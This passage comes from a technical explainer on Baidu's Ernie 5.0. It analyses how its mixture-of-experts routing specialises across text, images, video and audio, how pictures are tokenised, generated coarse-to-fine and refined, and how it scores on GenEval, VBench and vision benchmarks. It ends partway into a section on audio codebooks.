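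Separate groups of experts also cause engineering problems. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does not support two common speedups for the vision-language versions of Ernie 4.5: torch.compile, which translates a model's code into faster code, and CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations. According to vLLM's guide to *ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-PT*, the reason is the mixed architecture.

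Not all developers use a single pool of experts for every medium. *MoST* (2026) describes a model for speech and text whose router sends each token to experts for its own medium, while one shared expert processes every token. A survey, *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), places such designs on a scale from fixed experts for each medium to shared experts that specialize on their own. Ernie 4.5 is close to the fixed end of this scale, and Ernie 5.0 is close to the shared end.

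### Which experts the media use

To see what the router had learned, the ERNIE Team recorded how often each expert was active for different media and tasks, and published the patterns for the first, a middle and the last layer. Some experts were often active for all four media: text, images, video and sound. The rest were much more active for particular media than for others. Activity was concentrated in fewer experts for images, video and sound than for text. The model also relied on fewer experts to generate images and handle audio than to read text or interpret images.

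The same thing happens in other models. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that the experts in Google's Gemma-4 26B-A4B fall into two clear groups, one leaning toward text and the other toward images. Some experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B also have such preferences, but most in Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL-A3B look neutral. The paper suggests this may be because the first two models have 128 experts per layer and Kimi-VL has 64. Three models are too few to settle that, since they differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, Ernie 5.0 should show strong specialization, because it probably has many small experts.

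To compare media with each other, the ERNIE Team took the 25 percent of experts that each medium used most and measured how far these sets overlap. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

With 64 experts, each set has 16 members. The IoU is 1 if the sets are identical, 8/24 (0.33) if they share 8 experts, and 0 if they share none. If the sets were chosen at random, an expert would have a 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 chance of being in both and a 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16 chance of being in at least one, which gives an IoU of about 1/7, or 0.14. A value near 0.14 therefore means that the sets for two media overlap about as much as independently chosen sets would. Only a value clearly below 0.14 means that the two media tend to use different experts.

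Text overlapped more with audio than with images or video. The team does not explain this, but a plausible reason is that the audio tokens carry information about words. Much of the audio is presumably speech, and Baidu trained the audio tokenizer to imitate a speech recognition model.

The experts used for text overlapped more with those used for images and video in the deeper layers. The team interprets this as early layers handling features specific to each medium and later layers handling meaning the media share. Tong and colleagues found something similar in a model with 256 experts per layer. They counted an expert as a text expert if it was more than three times as likely to process a given text token as a given image token, as a vision expert if the reverse was true, and otherwise as multimodal. Text experts dominated the early layers, and the later layers had more vision and multimodal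 experts.

The smaller models of Shukor and colleagues showed a different pattern. Specialization was strongest in the early layers, weaker in the middle, and stronger again toward the end. These models predict only text, so their last layers may have needed less of the information in the image tokens.

Baidu found that Ernie 5.0 used largely the same experts for interpreting images and interpreting video, and likewise for generating images and generating video. This fits a design that treats an image as a video with one frame. But the overlap between interpreting and generating was "relatively low". Tong and colleagues found the opposite in their model. In every layer, the experts it used heavily to describe images were also the ones it used heavily to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

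The two teams used different measures, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it. A more likely cause is that the models received different kinds of input. Tong and colleagues gave their model the same kind of image representation for both tasks, whereas Ernie 5.0 uses continuous features to interpret a picture and coarser, discrete tokens to generate one. The vectors that reach its router therefore differ from the start, so it isn't surprising that they go to different experts.

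Baidu's result fits poorly with one of the ERNIE Team's arguments for the design, that understanding and generation strengthen each other within a single backbone. If the two tasks mostly use different experts, they would have to strengthen each other largely through the attention steps, the less specialized experts, or other parameters that every token uses. This is possible, but the routing data provide no evidence for it.

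Overlap among the top 25 percent of experts also doesn't account for how many tokens each expert processes, so it is least informative for media whose tokens go to the fewest experts. If nearly all audio tokens go to 10 percent of the experts, for example, the top quarter for audio includes another 15 percent that audio barely uses, and these count as much as the heavily used ones.

For the spread of tokens over the experts, the ERNIE Team used normalized entropy:

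NE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

N is the number of experts and pᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives. The result is 1 if all experts receive the same share and 0 if one expert receives every token. In a layer with four experts that sends each token to one of them, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.94, and dividing by ln 4 (1.39) gives a result of 0.68. Shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a result of 0.92.

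The same degree of specialization gives a higher normalized entropy when a model has more experts. If a medium uses only two of four experts, equally often, its normalized entropy is 0.5. If it uses only 128 of 256, the value is ln 128 / ln 256, or 0.875, although half the experts still process no tokens of that medium. In a model with many experts, the value can therefore be high even when the experts are quite specialized.

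For text, the normalized entropy was high and stable through almost all layers and dipped slightly in the last. For image understanding, the spread was even in the middle layers and less even at both ends, which resembles the pattern that Shukor and colleagues found. For visual generation and audio, the spread was moderately even in the first layer, less even in the lower layers, somewhat more even toward the middle and then unsteadily less even in the upper layers.

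The ERNIE Team found no severe imbalance among the experts in Ernie 5.0's first layer, where many developers use an ordinary feed-forward network because they assume routing is unstable so early in the model. This may not hold for every training method. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports the problem with Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights. Baidu does not name its optimizer in the training recipe.

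In the introduction to its report, the team writes that task requirements shape the experts' roles more than the boundaries between media do, but its detailed discussion emphasizes "pronounced expert specialization across modalities". There is evidence for both. The gap between interpreting and generating pictures is a difference of task within one medium, but many experts are used more for some media than for others.

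### Shared against separate experts

These measurements describe only one trained model, so they don't show that a shared pool works better than separate ones. If experts specialize by medium without any instruction, a critic could even take that as a sign that the media need separate experts and that Ernie 4.5's design was right. Testing this requires training two models that differ only in whether the media share a pool.

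Baidu has not published such a pair. The introduction to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* mentions ablation results that highlight the effectiveness of the routing, but the evaluation chapter reports only the usage patterns. The team also credits the routing and the shared backbone for the base model's lead on difficult exam questions. The base model scored 75.6 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, against 68.3 for a DeepSeek base model and 67.2 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. But a comparison with other developers' models cannot isolate the effect of routing.

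In the newest controlled study, Tong and colleagues compared several designs using the same data and amount of computing. They began with a Transformer that passed text and image tokens through the same feed-forward network. Giving each medium its own network lowered the perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised the score on DPG, a test of how well generated images match their descriptions, from 0.45 to 0.47. A better image encoder improved these results to 15.06 and 0.57. Replacing the two networks with a pool of experts and a learned router lowered the perplexity to 12.49 and raised the DPG score to 0.63. The pool also outperformed a design in which each medium has its own attention parameters as well as its own feed-forward network.

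This result seems to favor Baidu's approach, but the models did not have equal numbers of parameters. The standard version with two networks has 2.3 billion, while the researchers' main mixture-of-experts models have about 13.5 billion. When the researchers raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 and kept 16 active, predictions of text and images both kept improving. Part of the gain over separate networks must therefore come from the larger pool, regardless of which media share it. Their 32-expert model also has 2.3 billion parameters, so it would have been a fairer comparison with the two-network version.

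Those experiments do support another of Baidu's choices, the very low share of active parameters. The best model in the series had 1,008 experts and used only 1.6 percent of them for each token. Making the experts smaller and more numerous also helped up to a point, which came earlier for images than for text.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a shared pool works better with a small reserved part. All versions had 256 experts, 16 of them active.

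| Design | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, other text | Image generation (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router chooses all 16 | 14.802 | 27.392 | 0.360 |
| One expert processes every token | 14.794 | 27.249 | 0.364 |
| One always-active expert for text, one for images | 14.785 | 27.161 | 0.367 |

The version with reserved experts did better on all three measures, but by less than 1 percent on text and by 2 percent on images. Baidu ruled out reserved experts when it decided that its routing would have no parameters for particular media. If the result holds for larger models, that decision reduces performance only slightly.

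Shukor and colleagues had compared the two approaches a year earlier. Some of their models had one feed-forward network for text and another for images. Others had eight shared experts, and the router chose one for each token. The shared experts did significantly better, both on image captions and on documents that mix text and images, but this comparison, too, was between eight networks and two.

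An older experiment, better matched in size, favors separate experts for text and images. In *MoMa*, Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) compared eight shared experts with four for text and four for images, measuring how much less computing each design needed than an ordinary Transformer to reach the same training loss.

| Design | Overall saving | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 shared experts | 3× | 3× | 2.8× |
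| 4 text and 4 image experts | 3.7× | 2.6× | 5.2× |

Separating the experts greatly improved results for images but worsened them for text, which had only half as many experts to draw on. The model with separate groups processed 17 percent fewer tokens per second in training than the ordinary Transformer, while the one with shared experts processed 9 percent fewer. Multiplying the savings by the remaining speed gives about 3.1 for separate experts and 2.7 for shared ones, so the advantage of separate experts shrinks from 23 percent to about 12 percent in actual training time.

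There are two reasons to doubt that this result applies to Ernie 5.0. A shared pool of eight experts has little room to form specialized groups, whereas Baidu describes its own experts as "fine-grained", meaning many and small. Lin and colleagues also let each expert pick the highest-scoring tokens in a batch, up to a fixed number, so text and image tokens competed for places in the shared pool. Usually, every token gets its k experts.

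Letting the experts choose guarantees even loads, but whether an expert picks a token can then depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when a model generates text step by step. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with 9 layers, 16 experts and 2 experts per token, the choices could leak about 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next one. Lin and colleagues had to train additional routers to predict the experts' choices without using later tokens.

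The comparisons that favor sharing thus gave the shared pool more parameters. The comparison that matched the number of experts used few experts and a different kind of routing, and none of the comparisons included sound. Baidu could have tested its main argument for the new design directly, and with little computing, by training two small models, one with a shared pool and one with the same experts divided among the media. Each could have been the size of the model it built for its tests of elastic training, which had 64 experts and 3.2 billion parameters.

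## How images and video go in and come out

Ernie 5.0 represents the images it interprets differently from those it generates. An uploaded photograph enters the backbone as continuous vectors that keep as much detail as possible. The backbone outputs a generated picture as bits, one resolution after another, and a separate model then adds fine detail. Ernie 5.0 treats an image as a single-frame video, so the same components handle images and video.

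### From pixels to input tokens

Two networks process an uploaded picture. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over it and computes features from the pixels around each point, which works well for edges, textures and small print. A vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from the whole picture. The ViT's vectors carry more information than the CNN's about what the picture shows, such as whether a dark line is part of a letter or a crack in a wall.

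The two sets of features do not line up in space. Baidu first tried joining them with a small feed-forward network, but they interfered with each other and the model interpreted images less well. Baidu then built an attention-based patch merger, which combines the features and reduces the number of tokens.

The merger turns K = 4 neighboring patches of an image into one token, or K = 16 patches from four neighboring frames of a video. The table uses a photograph and an eight-frame video as examples. It assumes 32×32 patches per image or video frame, since Baidu does not give the real number. The photograph's 1,024 patches become 256 tokens, and the video's 8,192 patches become 512. D(cnn), D(vit) and D(backbone) are the vector lengths in the three networks.

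| Step | Photograph | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The CNN computes features | 256 × 4 × D(cnn) | 512 × 16 × D(cnn) |
| The ViT computes features | 256 × 4 × D(vit) | 512 × 16 × D(vit) |
| A projection brings the CNN vectors to the ViT's length | 256 × 4 × D(vit) | 512 × 16 × D(vit) |
| The merger places both sets side by side | 256 × 8 × D(vit) | 512 × 32 × D(vit) |
| Attention mixes the vectors within each group | 256 × 8 × D(vit) | 512 × 32 × D(vit) |
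| The merger averages each group | 256 × D(vit) | 512 × D(vit) |
| A projection brings the result to the backbone's hidden size | 256 × D(backbone) | 512 × D(backbone) |

The attention step matters because a plain average would give each of the eight vectors in a group the same weight, 1/8. A decimal point in one corner of a chart would then nearly vanish among the blank patches around it. With attention, each vector first becomes a weighted sum of the contents vⱼ of all the vectors in its group:

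zᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Averaging the results gives (leaving out the split into several attention heads)

f = (1/2K) · Σ zᵢ = Σ āⱼ · vⱼ

where āⱼ is the average attention that vector j receives from its group. The final token is therefore still an average, but its weights depend on what the patches contain. The patch with the decimal point could get a weight of 1/2.

The step also takes little compute, because vectors attend only to others in their group. For the photograph, this means 256 × 8 × 8, or about 16,000, comparisons, whereas attention among all 2,048 vectors would require about 4.2 million.

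According to the ERNIE Team, the merger outperforms both the CNN alone and the ViT alone on many benchmarks, especially on documents and charts. That is plausible, since a document's meaning can depend on a few pixels, but the team published no scores for the single-path versions or for the feed-forward version that it rejected. It is also unclear how much detail the model loses when 16 patches from four frames share one token. In the example, a video frame gets 64 tokens, a quarter as many as a photograph of the same size.

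### Storing a picture as bits

To generate pictures the same way it generates text, the backbone needs a fixed set of options to choose from, which the visual tokenizer provides. The tokenizer's encoder compresses a picture into a grid of short vectors, a quantizer reduces each number in the vectors to a bit, and a decoder converts the bits back into pixels. In the simplest version of this bit-wise quantization, positive numbers become 1 and negative numbers become 0, so the vector (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −1.2) becomes 1010.

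A token with d bits can take 2^d values, so 16 bits give 65,536. *VideoAR* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 bits, which give about 281 trillion. The paper describes a small video generator that Baidu built with the method it also used for Ernie 5.0, and it contains most of the published experiments behind that method.

No output head could compute a separate probability for each of 281 trillion values. The model instead makes 48 yes-or-no predictions, one for each bit:

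p(token) = p(b₁) · p(b₂) · … · p(b₄₈)

Each factor also depends on the text and the parts of the picture that already exist. With this shortcut, the bits of one token cannot depend on each other's final values, so the model may produce two bits that are each likely but unlikely in combination.

Baidu does not disclose how many bits per token Ernie 5.0 uses. It trained a series of tokenizers, each with more bits than the last, and switched from one to the next while training the backbone. A switch from 16 bits to 32, for instance, would raise the number of possible values per token from 65,536 to 4.3 billion. The backbone learned rough pictures from a small vocabulary before it had to predict finer ones. The ERNIE Team says this prevented instability early in training and improved the generated images, but it published no comparison with a run that used the final tokenizer from the start.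 It also does not say whether a bit keeps its meaning from one tokenizer to the next. If it doesn't, the backbone would have to relearn part of the code after every switch.

The tokenizer learned from several signals besides the original pixels. One came from a discriminator, a network trained to tell reconstructed pictures from real ones. Another kept its features close to those of existing large vision models.

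Baidu first trained the tokenizer on images, then extended it to video by giving its filters a time dimension. To do this, Ji and colleagues copied the image weights into the part of each filter that processes the current frame. The filters use only the current and earlier frames, so the tokenizer can process a long video piece by piece.

VideoAR's tokenizer shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and, after the first frame, time by a factor of 4. A clip of 17 frames at 128×128 pixels becomes five grids of 8×8 tokens. To measure what this loses, Ji and colleagues computed the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of real and reconstructed videos and is lower when they are more alike. VideoAR's tokenizer scored 61, close to the older MAGVIT at 58 but clearly worse than OmniTokenizer at 42, though both of those use four times as many tokens per clip.

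### Predicting one resolution at a time

The order in which a model generates text, one token at a time from left to right and top to bottom, suits images poorly. *Next-Scale Autoregressive Models for Text-to-Motion Generation* (2026) explains that the encoder's filters mix information from all directions, so a token in the top row already depends on what lies below it. Generating an image from coarse to fine avoids this problem because each step covers the whole image.

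According to the survey *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024), the idea grew out of RQ-VAE, a model that stored several codes for each position, each correcting the error left by the previous ones. VAR then used one grid of codes per resolution. According to *WALL-SS* (2026), Infinity later added bit-wise codes and a method for correcting earlier mistakes, and InfinityStar extended the approach to video, generating one short clip after another.

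Each grid stores only what the coarser grids have missed. Take four neighboring points with brightness values of 90, 70, 60 and 20. The coarsest grid stores their average, 60. The next grid stores the differences, +30, +10, 0 and −40, and adding these to 60 restores the original values. The real tokenizer does this with vectors and rounds them to bits, so some error remains at every level for the next one to reduce. If Rₖ is the grid at resolution k, and "up" means enlarging it to full size, the complete picture is

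F ≈ up(R₁) + up(R₂) + … + up(R_K)

To predict the next grid, VideoAR adds up the grids it has so far and resizes the sum to the new resolution. In the example, the model receives the value 60 at all four points and predicts the four differences.

The attention mask determines which tokens can exchange information. Tokens at the same resolution attend to each other and to all coarser grids and earlier frames, but not to finer grids or later frames. The table applies this rule to a video with two frames and two resolutions.

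| Tokens in | Text prompt | Frame 1, 1×1 | Frame 1, 2×2 | Frame 2, 1×1 | Frame 2, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, 1×1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Frame 1, 2×2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Frame 2, 1×1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Frame 2, 2×2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every token in a grid can attend to all the others during training without revealing the answers, because the vectors at those positions come from the coarser picture, not from the values the model has to predict. The model can therefore use the inputs at all four positions in a 2×2 grid to predict each token. Standard software doesn't handle this mixed pattern of attention well, so Baidu used a specialized tool called FlashMask.

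### Predicting one frame at a time

For video, the model completes all resolutions of one frame and then starts the next. The ERNIE Team calls the whole procedure next-frame-and-scale prediction. In the notation of Ji and colleagues, the probability of grid k in frame t is

p(grid k of frame t | all earlier frames, coarser grids of frame t, text)

The model starts the coarsest grid of each new frame from the features of the previous frame, so it does not have to rebuild an unchanged background from scratch. A "frame" here is one step of the compressed video. With VideoAR's compression, each step after the first covers four frames of actual video, which the model predicts together.

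This method is fast. Ji and colleagues tested it on UCF-101, a collection of short clips of human actions such as playing the drums, and compared it with PAR-4x, the best earlier autoregressive model in their table.

| Model | Parameters | FVD of generated clips | Steps | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-4x | 792 million | 99.5 | 323 | 11.27 |
| VideoAR-L | 926 million | 90.3 | 30 | 0.86 |
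| VideoAR-XL | 2.0 billion | 88.6 | 30 | 1.12 |

VideoAR-L generated better clips thirteen times faster, with slightly more parameters. Doubling its size improved the score by less than 2 percent, so on this small dataset most of the gain seems to come from the method.

Whether a frame is the right unit is less certain. *Autoregressive Video Generation beyond Next Frames Prediction* (2025), whose system is also called VideoAR, compares several units and reports that cubes, which cover part of the picture over several frames, give the best quality, speed and consistency over time. Baidu's use of frames has the advantage of letting the model treat an image as a video that stops after one frame. But Ji and colleagues did not test cubes, and they discuss InfinityStar's clips without directly comparing results.

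### Keeping mistakes from piling up

During training, an autoregressive video model usually predicts from the true earlier frames. When it generates a video, it has only its own predictions, so early errors can affect everything that follows (*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, 2026). For example, if a face comes out slightly wrong in one frame, the model bases the face in the next frame on that error.

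Baidu's main remedy is to train the model to produce the right picture from damaged input, in which some bits of the earlier tokens have been flipped at random. In the brightness example, suppose damage changes the stored average from 60 to 50. Ji and colleagues recalculate the target differences as +40, +20, +10 and −30, so that adding them to 50 still gives the correct brightness values. This teaches the model to repair mistakes in the coarser grids instead of building on them.

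VideoAR flips a random share of the bits, initially between 0 and 25 percent, which averages about six of a token's 48 bits. It raises both limits by one percentage point with each frame to imitate how errors accumulate in a long video. The coarsest grid of each frame also gets at least as large a share of flipped bits as the finest grid of the previous frame, because it starts from that frame's features.

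The team measured these steps on UCF-101 by adding one component at a time:

| Version | FVD |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.04 |
| With position encoding for time, height and width | 94.95 |
| With bit flips that increase over time | 93.57 |
| With errors carried over between frames | 92.50 |

Every addition helped, but the two that target accumulating errors together lowered the FVD by only 2.6 percent. Each version trained for just 1,000 steps, and the clips had only five compressed frames, which left little room for errors to accumulate. The benefit could be much larger in long videos, where it matters most, but Ji and colleagues write that they have not thoroughly explored consistency over long periods. Their largest model generates four-second clips, which it can extend repeatedly to more than 20 seconds.

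The ERNIE Team confirms that it flipped bits when training Ernie 5.0 but doesn't specify whether it also used the rising schedule. It also restricted which earlier frames the model can use in two ways. With windowed temporal attention, each frame attends only to the most recent ones. Random frame masking hides some of those during training. If the window is four frames and masking hides each with a probability of 1/4, frame 10 can attend to an average of three of the frames from 6 to 9. The model therefore can't rely on copying any particular frame, which makes a flawed frame less harmful. The likely drawback of a short window is that an object that leaves the scene for a while may look different when it returns.

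In VideoAR, frame masking raised the overall score on VBench, a benchmark for generated video, from 76.22 to 77.00. The visual quality score rose from 78.63 to 79.78, but the score for how well the video matches the prompt fell from 66.64 to 65.89.

Baidu also changed how much each resolution counts in the training loss. In an image with grids from 1×1 to 16×16, doubling each time, the finest grid holds 256 of the 341 tokens and the coarsest holds one. If every token counted equally, the finest grid would make up three quarters of the loss, even though a mistake in the coarsest one affects the whole picture. The ERNIE Team therefore gave more weight to the early, coarse predictions. It does not publish the weights, but for all five grids to have equal influence, the coarsest token would have to count 256 times as much as each of the finest.

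### The second model that finishes the picture

A separate diffusion model, the refiner, produces the high-resolution output because the backbone would need too many tokens to do so. With VideoAR's compression, an image of 512×512 pixels has 1,024 tokens in its finest grid, and one of 1024×1024 pixels has 4,096. If images get a fixed share of the tokens in each training batch, the batch can hold only a quarter as many of the larger ones. The ERNIE Team found that training is less stable with so few images per batch. For video, the number of tokens also grows with the number of frames.

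Baidu trained the refiner to reconstruct high-resolution pictures and videos from deliberately degraded low-resolution copies. The degradation presumably prepares it for the backbone's output, which has flaws that an image that had only been shrunk would not have.

VideoAR's results suggest another motive for using a refiner. Ji and colleagues describe no refiner for that model, and their four-billion-parameter version had the lowest image quality of the eight systems in their VBench comparison, scoring 60.71 against 67.56 for Tencent's HunyuanVideo. But it was the best at including the objects that the prompt asked for. A model with these strengths and weaknesses is well suited to a design in which the backbone determines what appears and where, and a diffusion model then improves the image quality.

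The ERNIE Team writes that the refiner completely preserves the meaning and structure of the backbone's picture. This is hard to believe for very small details, because if a sign is too small to read in the low-resolution version, the refiner has to make up the shapes of the letters. Baidu doesn't give the two resolutions or compare pictures before and after refinement.

### How unified is it?

A picture takes three forms in Ernie 5.0, although Baidu calls the model's handling of images and video "unified". It enters as continuous vectors and leaves the backbone as discrete bits, and a diffusion model outside the backbone produces the final pixels.

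Baidu uses continuous vectors for input because the tokenizer compresses its features to one number per bit, which discards details that the model needs to interpret a picture. A 48-bit token can hold far less than a vector of 1,000 numbers, which has a capacity of perhaps 16,000 bits at ordinary precision, although no network uses all of it. Baidu chose discrete output so that the backbone could learn pictures the same way it learns text. It kept the refiner separate to save tokens and to keep the diffusion loss out of the backbone.

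These are good engineering reasons, but they further weaken the argument that understanding and generation strengthen each other. If the model used the same tokens for both, practice at drawing small details would train it on the same vectors it receives when it interprets a photograph. In Ernie 5.0 that benefit has to transfer from one representation to another, and the two tasks also use largely different experts. Baidu published no test of the claim, though a small experiment could have compared how well two models interpret pictures, one trained with image generation and one without.

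The separation could matter most for editing. Suppose a user asks Ernie 5.0 to draw a street and then to change the text on a shop sign. The model could work from the bits already in its sequence, which lack the refiner's details, or the system could send the finished picture through the input path again. The ERNIE Team says its input features are meant partly for pixel-level editing, but it does not describe how the model edits a picture it has drawn, and it reports no editing benchmark.

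The word is accurate for the backbone, but Ernie 5.0 as a whole is not a single model from pixels to pixels. The backbone processes the photograph, the question about it and the bits of a new picture in a single sequence, whereas in some other systems a language model writes a description and passes it to an image generator.

### How good the generated pictures and videos are

The ERNIE Team evaluated generated images with GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches its prompt, for example in the objects it shows and their number, color and position. GenEval uses an object detector for most of these checks.

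| Model | Developer | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 91.0 |
| Ernie 5.0 | Baidu | 90.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 89.0 |
| Ernie 5.0, base model | Baidu | 88.4 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 85.4 |
| GPT-Image | OpenAI | 84.0 |

This is a strong result for a model that also handles text and sound, since the competing models in the table are specialized image generators. The base model's score shows that most of the ability came from pre-training. But the ERNIE Team goes too far in concluding that Ernie 5.0 produces beautiful and finely detailed images. GenEval does not measure beauty, and a blurry picture of two red cups can pass if the detector recognizes them.

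Even the order at the top of the table is uncertain. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes a different Baidu model, gives Qwen-Image a GenEval score equivalent to 87 out of 100, rather than the 91.0 in the table. With that figure, Ernie 5.0 would be first. Neither report explains the discrepancy, but the two teams may have tested different versions of Qwen-Image.

The team tested video generation with VBench. Its quality score measures traits such as smooth motion and sharp frames, and its semantic score measures how well the video matches the prompt. The last row comes from Ji and colleagues.

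| Model | Quality | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | 85.70 | 82.49 | 85.06 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 84.40 | 83.40 | 84.20 |
| Ernie 5.0, base model | 84.14 | 82.31 | 83.78 |
| Wan2.1-14B (Alibaba) | 85.59 | 76.11 | 83.69 |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 85.07 | 76.88 | 83.43 |
| VideoAR, 4 billion parameters | 82.88 | 77.15 | 81.74 |

The overall scores match the formula

overall = (4 · quality + semantic) / 5

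so quality counts four times as much. Ernie 5.0's semantic lead over Veo 3 is worth about 0.2 points, and its deficit in quality costs it about 1.0. It beats the two Chinese diffusion models only because it follows prompts much better. Its visual quality is lower than theirs, even if the gap is small.

VideoAR is a useful comparison because it also uses next-frame-and-scale prediction. Ernie 5.0 scores 6.25 points higher than VideoAR on the semantic measure but only 1.52 points higher on quality. This fits Baidu's argument that a backbone with better language understanding helps video generation, but it doesn't prove the argument, because Ernie 5.0 also had far more parameters, different data and a refiner.

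GenEval has lost much of its value for ranking the best systems. In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, from spring 2026, the highest score is 0.89, and eight models from other developers score between 0.80 and 0.87. Every model in the table scores at least 0.93 for drawing a single object. Qwen-Image also outscores FLUX.2-klein and Z-Image-Turbo on GenEval, but human judges in Baidu's own test preferred both of them to Qwen-Image. That test included newer rivals, such as Nano Banana 2.0 and Seedream 5.0, that were not in Ernie 5.0's evaluation.

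### Baidu's other image generator

On 15 April 2026, ten weeks after the technical report on Ernie 5.0, Baidu released ERNIE-Image, an image generator with open weights. Despite the name, it does not use Ernie 5.0's design. It is a diffusion model whose 8-billion-parameter Transformer processes a compressed version of the entire picture at every step. It has no discrete visual tokens and no experts, and it cannot answer questions about a photograph.

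It also takes little from Baidu's main model. The component that compresses and restores pictures comes from FLUX.2, a model by the German company Black Forest Labs. Its text encoder is Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral. To vary the prompts in its training data, the team used Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, one of Baidu's competitors.

ERNIE-Image, a much smaller specialized image model, scores 0.89 on GenEval, about 0.01 below Ernie 5.0. It runs on consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu open-sources Ernie-Image model, bringing top-tier rendering to consumer GPUs* (2026).

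Baidu probably built ERNIE-Image to serve a different purpose from Ernie 5.0, rather than because it had lost faith in the unified approach. The ERNIE-Image team wanted an open model that people could run and adapt themselves, and a 2.4-trillion-parameter backbone is too large for that. Still, a company that only needs to generate images has little reason to choose Ernie 5.0's architecture. The case for it depends on tasks that combine seeing, reasoning and drawing, which GenEval and VBench do not test.

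### How well it interprets what it sees

The ERNIE Team tested image and video understanding on 22 benchmarks with its own evaluation software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19, Ernie 5.0 on two and GPT-5 on one. The table shows a selection of the results, including the base model's scores where Baidu published them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ernie 5.0 base | Ernie 5.0 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
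|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | university-level questions with images | – | 68.63 | 68.28 | 78.40 | 81.00 |
| MathVision | mathematics with diagrams | 68.75 | 74.34 | 71.84 | 78.06 | 87.27 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | conclusions from scientific charts | 62.70 | 67.10 | 63.00 | 81.10 | 81.40 |
| DocVQA | reading documents | – | 95.45 | 95.44 | 94.16 | 90.70 |
| VLMsAreBlind | simple geometry, such as crossing lines | – | 91.38 | 75.13 | 69.60 | 80.83 |
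| BLINK | basic visual perception | 64.12 | 70.02 | 66.60 | 70.39 | 77.49 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos with subtitles | – | 81.35 | 80.97 | 87.36 | 88.40 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is the most useful comparison for the architecture because it is a capable model that interprets pictures but cannot generate them. Ernie 5.0 scored higher on 16 of the 22 tests, often by a small margin. Learning to generate images, video and sound therefore did not make Ernie 5.0 fall behind Qwen3-VL, although differences in the models' size and data could hide some harm to its performance.

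Ernie 5.0 trails Gemini 3 Pro most on tests that require reasoning about a picture. The gap is more than 12 points on MMMU-Pro and 14 on the reasoning questions of CharXiv, but only about 2 on ChartQA, which mostly requires reading values from a chart. Post-training raised the ChartQA score by only 0.12, but it raised the score on VisualPuzzles, a test of visual logic, by more than 10. Most of Ernie 5.0's ability to read a picture was evidently in place after pre-training, and it falls short of Gemini 3 Pro largely in reasoning. Video is an exception, since Ernie 5.0 came fourth of five on all three video tests, including one that mainly concerns everyday footage. The merger's strong compression of video may be a cause, but Baidu did not test other settings.

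Ernie 5.0 scored 91.38 on VLMsAreBlind, more than 10 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark consists of tasks that are trivial for people, such as counting the points where two lines cross, and a CNN path that preserves fine detail should help with them. If that path explained the score, Ernie 5.0 should also do unusually well on other tests of perception, but it ranked fourth of five on BLINK and last on CharXiv's descriptive questions, which ask what a chart shows. Training data that resembled the benchmark's tasks would explain the result at least as well as the CNN path does.

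In these comparisons, which all date from February 2026, Ernie 5.0 was close to Alibaba's specialist vision model and well behind Google's best model at the time on most visual tasks.

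## How sound goes in and comes out

Ernie 5.0 uses the same discrete codes for audio input and output, whereas it takes in images as continuous vectors and generates them as bits. An audio tokenizer, which Baidu trained beforehand, divides a recording into 12.5 time steps per second and represents each step with several codes. The codes for one step form the group that the model predicts under its shared training objective.

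### Several codes for one moment

Each time step lasts 80 milliseconds, shorter than most spoken syllables. At 16,000 samples per second, each step contains 1,280 numbers. The tokenizer condenses them into one vector, and a quantizer then replaces the vector with an entry from a fixed list called a codebook.

A single codebook would have to be impossibly large. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) shows this for an audio codec, a system that compresses sound and restores it. At 80 bits per time step, one codebook would need 2⁸⁰ vectors, or about 10²⁴. The codec instead uses eight codebooks of 1,024 vectors each, one after another. A choice among 1,024 vectors takes 10 bits, so eight choices take 80, but the codec stores only 8,192 vectors.

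This method is called residual vector quantization (RVQ), and Ernie 5.0 uses it too. The quantizer picks the entry in the first codebook closest to the vector, subtracts it from the vector, and then picks the entry in the second codebook closest to the remaining error. In the example below, the vector is (5.3, −2.6). Each codebook has four entries: (±4, ±4) in the first, (±1, ±1) in the second and (±0.25, ±0.25) in the third.

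| Codebook | Vector to match | Closest entry | Error left | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.3, −2.6) | (4, −4) | (1.3, 1.4) | 1.91 |
| 2 | (1.3, 1.4) | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
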